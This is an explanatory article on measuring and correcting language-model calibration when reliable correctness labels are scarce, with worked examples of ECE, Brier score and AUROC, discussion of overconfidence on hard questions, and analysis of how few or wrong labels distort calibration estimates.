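# Calibrating language models on hard tasks when reliable labels are scarce

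## What calibration means and why correcting it usually takes labels

A language model is calibrated when the confidence that comes with its answers matches how often those answers are right. Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1, from the model itself or from a method applied to it, that serves as the probability that an answer is correct. People hold weather forecasters to the same standard. Take all the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain: if it rained on 70 in every 100 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level, and if it rained on only 50, the forecaster was overconfident. As a formula,

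P(correct | confidence = q) = q

for every q between 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this condition as their definition of perfect calibration, and add that no system meets it exactly in practice.

The condition concerns groups of answers, never a single one. A model that attaches 0.7 to everything and is right 70% of the time meets it, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out, even though its confidence gives no hint of which answers are the bad ones. Accuracy is a separate matter. Two models may both be right 90% of the time, and the more useful one is the one whose confidence drops on the other 10%. Developers rarely publish the relevant figures: Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through the public reports for nine recent model families, including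 GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found calibration results in none. (They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

Calibration also depends on the stage of training. A base model is a language model that has only been pre-trained on text. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions, satisfy preferences or reason. Much of that further training uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question with the better one marked. The mark doesn't show whether either answer is correct. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of four model families on a multiple-choice exam. They found that the post-trained versions, which are the ones most people use, were consistently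 overconfident.

### Where the confidence comes from

Four sources of confidence recur in the literature.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for each. The average over the answer's tokens can serve as confidence. The weakness is that these probabilities concern wording: a true claim with many possible phrasings may give each of them a low probability.
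- **Verbalized confidence.** The model states its confidence in words or numbers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow an answer with a line such as "Confidence: 61%". A plain request can also do the job: the prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asks for an answer together with a score from 0 to 100.
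- **P(True).** Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability of the "True" option is the confidence.
- **Self-consistency.** This is the probability that another answer sampled from the same model to the same question agrees with the given one. If 7 of 10 further samples agree, the estimate is 0.7. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, are explicit that this is not a probability of being correct, and indeed a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

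The same model can be well calibrated by one of these sources and badly calibrated by another, so saying that a model "is calibrated" means little without naming the source.

### Measuring it on ten answers

The standard measures of calibration all need a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. A correctness label is a reliable record of whether the answer is right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and three of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right.

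Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into the same bin, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where N is the number of answers and nₘ the number in bin m. In the 0.9 bin accuracy is 3/5 = 0.6, a gap of 0.3. In the 0.6 bin it is 2/5 = 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

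The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports average confidence minus accuracy. For the ten answers that is 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the error is all overconfidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, Luo and colleagues used 10, and Zollo and colleagues used 12 with equal numbers of answers in each. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore mean little, especially when there are few answers, which adds sampling error.

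The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 3.05, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.305. More than half of the total comes from the two wrong answers at 0.9. By this measure, the invented model does worse than a model that attached 0.5 to every answer, which would score 0.25.

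If the model does that and attaches 0.5 to all ten answers, there is one bin, its accuracy is 0.5, and ECE is zero. But identical confidences don't help a user separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that anyone can push ECE toward zero by always reporting the overall accuracy. The Brier score is harder to game because it is a proper scoring rule, which means it rewards reporting the true probabilities. But it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a poor score doesn't show which is at fault.

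AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the separation alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the probability of winning a bet that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The ten original answers, five right and five wrong, form 25 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 of them and the lower in 4, and the other 12 are ties, which count half, so AUROC = (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. If every answer has a confidence of 0.5, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.50, the same as a coin flip.

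AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so it can miss overconfidence. If the model gave 0.9 confidence to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one, AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though the wrong answers would still have high confidence.

| Confidence attached to the same ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (three right), 0.6 on five (two right) | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
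| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on the five right, 0.8 on the five wrong | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which AUROC looks perfect even though none of the 10,000 answers has a confidence above 0.001.

Some researchers report only AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) does so on the grounds that verbalized confidence is often on the wrong scale and that self-consistency from a few samples can take only a few values. This is reasonable for comparing signals, but anyone who has to act on a confidence score still needs to convert a signal that ranks answers well into a probability, and the usual conversions require correctness labels.

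### Two corrections, and where the labels go in

Temperature scaling is the simplest. Before a model produces probabilities it produces a raw score zᵢ for each option, and the method divides all of these scores by one number T, the temperature:

p(option i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When T is above 1, the probabilities become less extreme. On a question with two options, for example, T = 2 turns 0.90 into 0.75. Changing T does not change which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same.

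1. Collect questions with known answers and record the model's raw scores for each.
2. Pick a trial value of T and compute the probabilities.
3. For each question, look up the probability of the correct answer and take its negative logarithm; average these over all questions. **This step uses the correctness labels.** Without them there is no way to know which probability to look up.
4. Try other values of T and keep the one with the lowest average.
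5. Apply that T to new questions, which need no labels.

Although crude, the method can work very well. Before large language models, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. Kadavath and colleagues tried it on an assistant Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (training that rewards the answers people prefer). The assistant looked very poorly calibrated, and setting T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three separate evaluations. At that setting, a confidence of 0.90 on a two-option question becomes about 0.71.

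More recent models show a similar effect, with exceptions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang et al., 2026) reports that temperature scaling with labels reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, from 0.17 to 0.02 on trivia questions. On the same questions, P(True) and verbalized confidence had ECEs of 0.25 and 0.18 without labels or adjustment. On a multiple-choice exam, however, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only from 0.26 to 0.23, so adjusting a single number is not always enough, even with labels.

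Isotonic regression is more flexible and works on any score, including verbalized confidence and self-consistency. It fits a step function f from score to accuracy that may stay level or rise but never fall, and it picks the one that minimizes Σᵢ (f(sᵢ) − yᵢ)², where sᵢ is the score of answer i and yᵢ its correctness label. The labels are thus inside the quantity to minimize. In practice:

1. Sort the answers from lowest to highest score.
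2. Write a 1 under each right answer and a 0 under each wrong one. **These are the correctness labels.**
3. Wherever the average falls from one block of answers to the next, merge the two blocks and give both their joint average. Repeat until the averages never fall.
4. Give each new answer the value of the block that its score lands in.

Suppose six answers have labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The first 1 comes before two 0s, so the method merges those three labels into one block with average 1/3, and the fitted values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. On the ten invented answers from earlier, the method maps 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.6, which lowers the Brier score from 0.305 to 0.24 and ECE to zero.

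That zero is not evidence of good calibration, because the same ten labels were used to fit the function and to test it. A fair test needs new labels. AUROC is still 0.60. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but cannot reverse their order, so it cannot fix a signal that ranks answers badly.

*An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) proved that with n labelled examples, the ECE of isotonic regression shrinks at least about as fast as n^(−1/6), up to a logarithmic factor. The result assumes nothing about how scores relate to outcomes, only that the labelled and new examples are independent draws from the same source. Ignoring the logarithmic factor, halving the bound takes 64 times as many labels. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the error may shrink faster on real data, but it gives some idea of why a few dozen expert-checked answers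 offer little assurance of good calibration.

### What makes a task hard

A task is hard, for the purposes of calibration without labels, when the model is often wrong on it and people cannot easily or reliably check the answers. Arithmetic can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on arithmetic questions where its median accuracy was only 21%, but a program generated both the questions and the answers, so roughly 10,000 labelled examples were easy to produce. Code with good unit tests is similar, because the tests provide labels even if the model constantly fails.

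Luo and colleagues note that building a reliable labelled set for mathematical problem solving or medical diagnosis takes expertise and a lot of time, and that temperature scaling performs poorly when labels are few. Lin and colleagues mention harder cases, such as economic forecasts and open problems in science or mathematics, where nobody knows the answer when the model gives one.

A correction fitted on easier questions, where labels are plentiful, may not work on hard ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled questions come from the same distribution as the ones the model will face, and a change in difficulty breaks that assumption. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3, after training on arithmetic questions it answered with 21% accuracy, was underconfident on a different set where its median accuracy was 65%. Moving a correction from easy questions to hard ones would probably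 cause the opposite error, overconfidence, and models already tend to be most overconfident on hard questions.

Unlabeled questions, however, are abundant. Deployed models receive them constantly and can answer each one many times. If some signal in those answers, or in another model's assessment of them, tracked correctness closely enough, it could replace yᵢ in the procedures above. Researchers call such a signal a proxy label. Which signals can serve as proxy labels, and when do they fail?

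## Why language models are most overconfident on hard questions

Language models tend to be much too confident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, and a proxy label has to correct this pattern. Psychologists described the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

The simplest account of it assumes no special weakness on hard questions. Accuracy falls as questions get harder. Confidence falls too, but more slowly, so a gap opens. A straight line is enough to show this:

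confidence = a + b × accuracy

Here accuracy is the share of right answers at a given level of difficulty, and a and b are fixed numbers for a given model. Overconfidence is then a − (1 − b) × accuracy. If b is 1, the gap is the same at every level of difficulty. If b is below 1, the gap grows as accuracy falls. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, for example:

| Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
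|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | +0.30 |

Michael and colleagues point to noise as the reason b would be below 1. A model can predict only imperfectly whether its answer will be right, so its confidence stays closer to the average than its accuracy does, an effect called regression to the mean.

Suppose half of the questions a model answers are easy and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. It correctly classifies 75% of each kind as easy or hard. Its accuracy is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75% on the questions it classifies as easy, and 45% on those it classifies as hard. If it reports 75% confidence on the first group and 45% on the second, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But its average confidence on the questions that are actually hard is 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 45% = 52.5%, well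 above its 30% accuracy, while its average confidence on the easy ones is 67.5%, below its 90% accuracy.

A model can be perfectly calibrated on a mixture of questions and still be overconfident by more than 20 percentage points on the hard half. Someone who asks it only hard questions would encounter that overconfidence. The hard-easy effect therefore does not prove that a model is badly calibrated overall, and good calibration on a mixed test is little assurance that the model is well calibrated on the hard questions.

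### Eleven models and a test built on life tables

Michael and colleagues measured the verbalized confidence of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study but added the comparison of question sets by difficulty later. The models' average confidence in their chosen answers was 88%, but only 79% of those answers were right.

That nine-point gap depends on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. They did very well on science trivia and SAT reading passages, where all except the smallest, Llama-3.1-8B, were underconfident. But this comparison is weak evidence that difficulty caused the overconfidence, because logic puzzles and science trivia differ in ways other than difficulty, and only 86 of the 230 LSAT questions remained after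 data cleaning.

Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of a question. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier without changing its subject.

The true probability comes from the life tables of the U.S. Social Security Administration, which list the chance qᵢ that a person of a given sex who reaches age i dies at that age. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years,

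P(guess within r years) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the probability of living to age i given the age already reached. It is the product of the chances of surviving each year in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has reached 100 and has a 40% chance of dying in each year from then on. The chance of dying at 100 is 0.4, at 101 it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and at 102 it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year thus has a 78.4% chance of being right.

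This gives an exact target for the model's confidence, and nobody has to record when a particular person died. It also gives an exact measure of difficulty, which Michael and colleagues define as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is correct. No other guess does better in the invented example, so the difficulty is 0.216.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a true probability of 92.0%. A line through these two points has slope b = 0.56 and crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at an accuracy of about 66%.

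Each LifeEval question includes the margin, so a model does not have to infer the difficulty from vague cues. The reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, used this information much better than the others, which Michael and colleagues call chat models.

| LifeEval average | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
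| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The fourth row is the slope from a regression of overconfidence on difficulty. When a question's best guess has a 20% chance of success instead of 80%, overconfidence is about 0.10 higher for a typical reasoning model and 0.44 higher for a typical chat model. Both groups guessed nearly as well as the tables allow (the ceiling was 56.8%), so the slope is roughly 1 − b, which puts b at about 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, which means its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

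The two groups overlap, however. The study classes Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a chat model, but its slope of 0.192 was about the same as that of OpenAI's o3 (0.189) and better than that of Claude Sonnet 4 (0.327), both classed as reasoning models. The reasoning models were also newer and larger on the whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to reason. The chat models were also prompted to work step by step, so the difference between the groups isn't simply due to reasoning models working through a problem before answering.

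LifeEval is also a single, unusual task. The models' training data may have included the life tables, and a reasoning model can probably estimate a rough survival curve before it states its confidence. No similar calculation is available for a hard legal or scientific question.

### When a model has to judge the difficulty for itself

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested how well models recognize difficulty that the question doesn't state. Thirty-eight models answered sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. In separate sessions, they rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it.

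The ratings were only weakly related to success, with a correlation of −0.185 (if higher ratings went reliably with failure, it would be close to −1). Sorting every pairing of a model with a problem by the model's rating shows where the relationship lies:

| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy | Problems the model never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 13% |
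| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 42% |

The models could identify the hardest problems to some extent, but in the lower half of the scale their ratings barely predicted whether they would succeed. Noise like this would produce a small b if the models based their confidence on the same impressions.

The experiment doesn't show that language models are most overconfident on hard questions. A difficulty rating is not a confidence score, because a model may correctly judge that a problem is hard for most people and still solve it. The confidence a model states after working through a problem also depends on that work. Akimitsu says models are "most confident" on the low-rated problems, but the ratings don't support that claim.

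In a second part of the experiment, Akimitsu made the problems harder by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, that left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, but the difficulty ratings did not rise. They fell by 0.18 points, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.071).

The loss was greatest where models had rated the original problem as easy. It was 17.6 points in the lowest quarter of difficulty ratings and 6.1 in the highest. The gap arises partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse when someone adds a distraction, and such cases were three times as common in the highest quarter. When Akimitsu left out every problem that a model solved less than half the time, the relationship between rating and loss weakened by about half.

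Zollo and colleagues looked for the same effect by comparing whole tests. They ran nine small open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems and six of those models on three sets of general questions, then plotted ECE against accuracy for the 36 combinations of model and test. ECE rose substantially as accuracy fell for the two standard confidence measures in the plot, token probabilities and verbalized confidence. The average ECE for token probabilities was 0.102 on mathematics and 0.293 on general questions, and for verbalized confidence it was 0.135 and 0.401.

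A method could produce a plot like this simply by attaching 0.95 confidence to every answer, which is the line with b = 0. Its ECE would be 0.05 on a test with 90% accuracy and 0.55 on a test with 40% accuracy. Good calibration on an easy test may therefore only reflect high confidence coinciding with high accuracy, a point that Zollo and colleagues credit to earlier work. Their method, which uses agreement between answers, had a fairly stable error across the range. The models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, so the plot provides little evidence about the largest systems.

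### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

For frontier models, the most extensive public record comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions written by subject experts from dozens of fields (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Each question has a definite answer that a web search won't quickly find. Models give their confidence along with each answer.

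The current results are on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. Its calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares weighted by bin size, and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. For the ten invented answers from the previous section, with gaps of 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.255, compared with an ECE of 0.25.

With this measure, the error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives an approximate ceiling on the model's average confidence. The last column shows this ceiling.

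| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Average confidence at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google DeepMind) | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

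When the benchmark came out, the models that Scale Labs tested had calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%. Han, Lee and colleagues noted in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025) that those two reasoning models had significantly lower errors than their predecessors. The first four models in the table, all from 2026, have errors between 38% and 51%.

Higher accuracy could account for most of this apparent progress in calibration. If a model attached 90% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would fall from 85% to 45% as its accuracy rose from 5% to 45%, even if it became no better at judging its own answers. The ceilings in the last column of the table are consistent with this. They lie between 81% and 97% and show no downward trend as accuracy improves, though average confidence could be well below them.

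Some models on the leaderboard do differ in confidence. The lowest calibration error is 20%, for a model with 46.5% accuracy, so its average confidence can't be much above 67%. Two other models have almost the same accuracy, 21.6% and 20.3%, but their calibration errors are 72% and 34%. They answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the exam can't explain the gap. The most accurate model, at 54.8%, has a calibration error of 39%. Scale Labs gives no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition with 46.1% accuracy.

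The organizers' selection method also inflated the early errors. An exact-answer question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if those models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 70% confidence, and 70 are right. If a filter keeps only the 30 questions the model got wrong, its accuracy on them is zero and it appears overconfident by 70 percentage points.

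The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, but later models probably share some of their mistakes. Wrong reference answers distort the measured errors further. The leaderboard is therefore better evidence of how models compare than of how overconfident any of them would be on expert questions that weren't selected because models failed them.

### How much post-training adds

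Training is a likely reason why models with similar accuracy differ so much in confidence. Luo and colleagues found overconfidence in post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, and Tan and colleagues found it with free-form answers in all three model families they tested.

Tan and colleagues also ran a comparison to help separate the effect of post-training from that of difficulty. The post-trained model answered each question, and they used its average token probability as its confidence. They then fed the same answers to the base model and took the average probability it gave the tokens in each one. Because the questions and answers are the same, accuracy is the same, and any difference in calibration comes from the probabilities the two models assign.

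The table gives the ECEs for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The search queries are generally harder for models that answer from memory.

| Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA: its own probabilities | TriviaQA: base model's | Natural Questions: its own probabilities | Natural Questions: base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
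| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| Olmo2-7B-Instruct | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

On TriviaQA, the post-trained models' own probabilities have an ECE 0.14 to 0.23 higher than the base models'. On Natural Questions the difference is 0.21 to 0.24, so post-training seems to raise ECE by a broadly similar amount on both sets.

The rest of the error is larger on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, even in the base models. The base models are close to calibrated on TriviaQA in two of the three families, but their ECE is 0.20 to 0.22 higher on Natural Questions. The post-trained models' ECE rises by 0.22 to 0.28 between the two sets, so most of that increase also appears when a base model supplies the probabilities. Post-training seems mainly to raise the line's a, while b is already below 1 in the base model.

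This division is rough, because ECEs don't strictly add up and the two question sets differ in more than difficulty. A base model may also give an answer a low probability just because it would have worded the answer differently, which would reduce its overconfidence even if it were no better at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The figures also concern token probabilities in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas LifeEval and Humanity's Last Exam measure verbalized confidence. Zollo and colleagues, who worked with reasoning models, found that confidence taken from base models was poorly calibrated.

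Olmo2, an open model family, allows a closer look, because its developers released versions from successive stages of post-training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each preference pair relative to the rejected one. The last is reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify. Tan and colleagues measured the ECE on TriviaQA after each stage:

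| Source of confidence | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

The calibration of token probabilities got worse at every stage of post-training. If the base model's ECE of 0.027 on the final model's answers is a fair starting point, most of the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training.

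But verbalized confidence improved over the same stages. Tan and colleagues think its quality depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions, which would explain why it was poor early on. The claim that post-training makes models overconfident is therefore well supported for token probabilities. For verbalized confidence, the effect depends on the stage of training, and the LifeEval results suggest that some kinds of post-training may help.

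Larger models had smaller errors with both the base model's probabilities and the post-trained model's own. In the Qwen2.5 family, the ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion with the post-trained model's probabilities, and from 0.112 to 0.044 with the base model's. Even at the largest size, the error was almost five times as large with the post-trained model's probabilities as with the base model's.

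Of the two sources of error, temperature scaling can come close to correcting the constant offset, which needs the same adjustment on every question, but the error that grows with difficulty needs a larger adjustment on harder questions. Tan and colleagues fitted temperature scaling for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with labels from one question set and then applied it to others. The model's ECE averaged 0.089 higher on the new sets than on the original set, which they attribute to shifts in accuracy between the sets.

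## What missing and wrong labels do to calibration estimates

Labels for hard questions are scarce, which makes calibration estimates noisy, and some are wrong, which shifts the estimates no matter how many labels there are.

### What a hundred labels can show

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions, always with a confidence very close to 0.5, and someone sorts the answers by confidence into ten groups of ten. On average five answers in each group are right, but in any one group it may be three or seven. The typical size of such deviations is the standard error of the group's accuracy:

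√(q(1 − q)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/10) ≈ 0.16

Here q is the true accuracy and n is the number of answers in the group. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so a group with three right answers and a group with seven each add a gap of 0.2 instead of cancelling out. If the deviations follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors. The measured ECE is therefore about 0.8 × 0.16 ≈ 0.13, although the model's true calibration error is zero.

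With N labels in M equal groups, the same reasoning gives an apparent ECE of about 0.4 × √(M/N). For ten groups:

| Labels | Answers per group | Standard error of a group's accuracy | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.158 | 0.126 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.079 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Halving the false error takes four times as many labels, and getting it below 0.01 takes about 16,000. A model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slightly lower apparent ECE, about 0.10 from 100 labels.

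*V-ECE* (2026) traces this inflation to using the same labels twice, once to estimate each group's accuracy and once to measure its distance from the confidence. Using separate labels for the two steps removes the inflation. In a simple version, half of the labels are used only to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident in each group, and the other half are used to measure the gap in that direction, keeping negative values. For a calibrated model, the positive and negative contributions average to zero. A wrong guess about the direction makes the estimate too low, but wrong guesses are likely mainly where the gap is small, and there they lower the estimate only slightly.

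Using fewer groups also reduces the noise. By the formula above, 100 labels in two groups give an apparent ECE of about 0.06. But a wide group can contain both overconfident and underconfident answers, whose errors cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can be too high or too low on a finite sample, and that adding groups doesn't always help. Futami and Fujisawa's *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derived upper limits on the bias and identified the number of groups that minimizes it.

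Sampling error distorts ECE most when a model is close to calibrated. If a model is overconfident by 0.4 in every group, sampling error will almost never make a group look underconfident, so the errors cancel across groups and the ECE estimate is about right. A hundred labels are therefore enough to detect severe overconfidence, but checking that a correction has removed it takes thousands.

Simpler measures can still be useful with only 100 labels. Average confidence minus accuracy then has a standard error of at most 0.05, and noise does not bias it. The same is true of the Brier score, because it is also a plain average over answers.

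### What wrong labels do

Assume that every label has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever the answer. An answer can get a "right" mark in two ways: it is right and the label is correct, or it is wrong and the label is too. If the true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With a label error rate of e = 0.15, a true accuracy of 0.9 is measured as 0.78 and a true accuracy of 0.1 as 0.22. Label errors move measured accuracy toward 0.5, so a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident at high confidence and underconfident at low confidence.

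Given a million of these labels, a calibrator such as isotonic regression will assign a confidence very close to 0.78 to answers with a true accuracy of 0.9. That confidence is 0.12 too low, but a test on new labels from the same source will show an ECE close to zero because those labels contain the same errors. More data from that source won't reveal the problem either.

Errors in real answer keys often go in one direction. On a question with an exact answer, such as a number, a wrong key rejects the right answer, and few wrong answers match the key. If a model's true accuracy is a, and the key rejects a share r of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, measured accuracy is a(1 − r). Software tests that check too little raise measured accuracy instead. If they accept a share s of wrong solutions and reject no right ones, measured accuracy is a + (1 − a)s.

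| True accuracy | 15% of labels wrong at random | Key rejects 15% of right answers | Key accepts 15% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.780 | 0.765 | 0.915 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 0.1 | 0.220 | 0.085 | 0.235 |

If an answer key marks 15% of right answers as wrong, a calibrated model looks overconfident at every confidence level, and most of all where it is most accurate. A calibrator fitted to those labels would never give a confidence above 0.85, even to answers that are certainly right.

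*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that covers all three cases:

measured accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the probability that a right answer gets a "right" mark and q₀ the probability that a wrong answer gets a "wrong" mark. Anyone who knows q₀ and q₁ can solve this for a. But they have to come from somewhere, usually a set of better labels, and a single pair of values is only valid if the error rates don't vary with the question. On hard tasks they almost certainly do.

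### How many labels are wrong on hard benchmarks

Audits have found many errors in the answer keys and tests of hard benchmarks, though the headline percentages describe different kinds of samples.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced on June 12 that Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The error rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest one. These percentages are shares of problems with errors, not values of e, because a flaw in a problem doesn't necessarily change how every answer to it is marked.

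Coding benchmarks use tests instead of answer keys. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects, all previously screened by human engineers. In the audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other tasks.

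Most of the flaws cause tests to reject working solutions. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. If the model was confident, the incorrect label counts against its calibration.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. The labels for those tasks may be accurate, but they show how a model performs on problems it has already seen. A correction fitted to them would probably leave the model overconfident on new problems.

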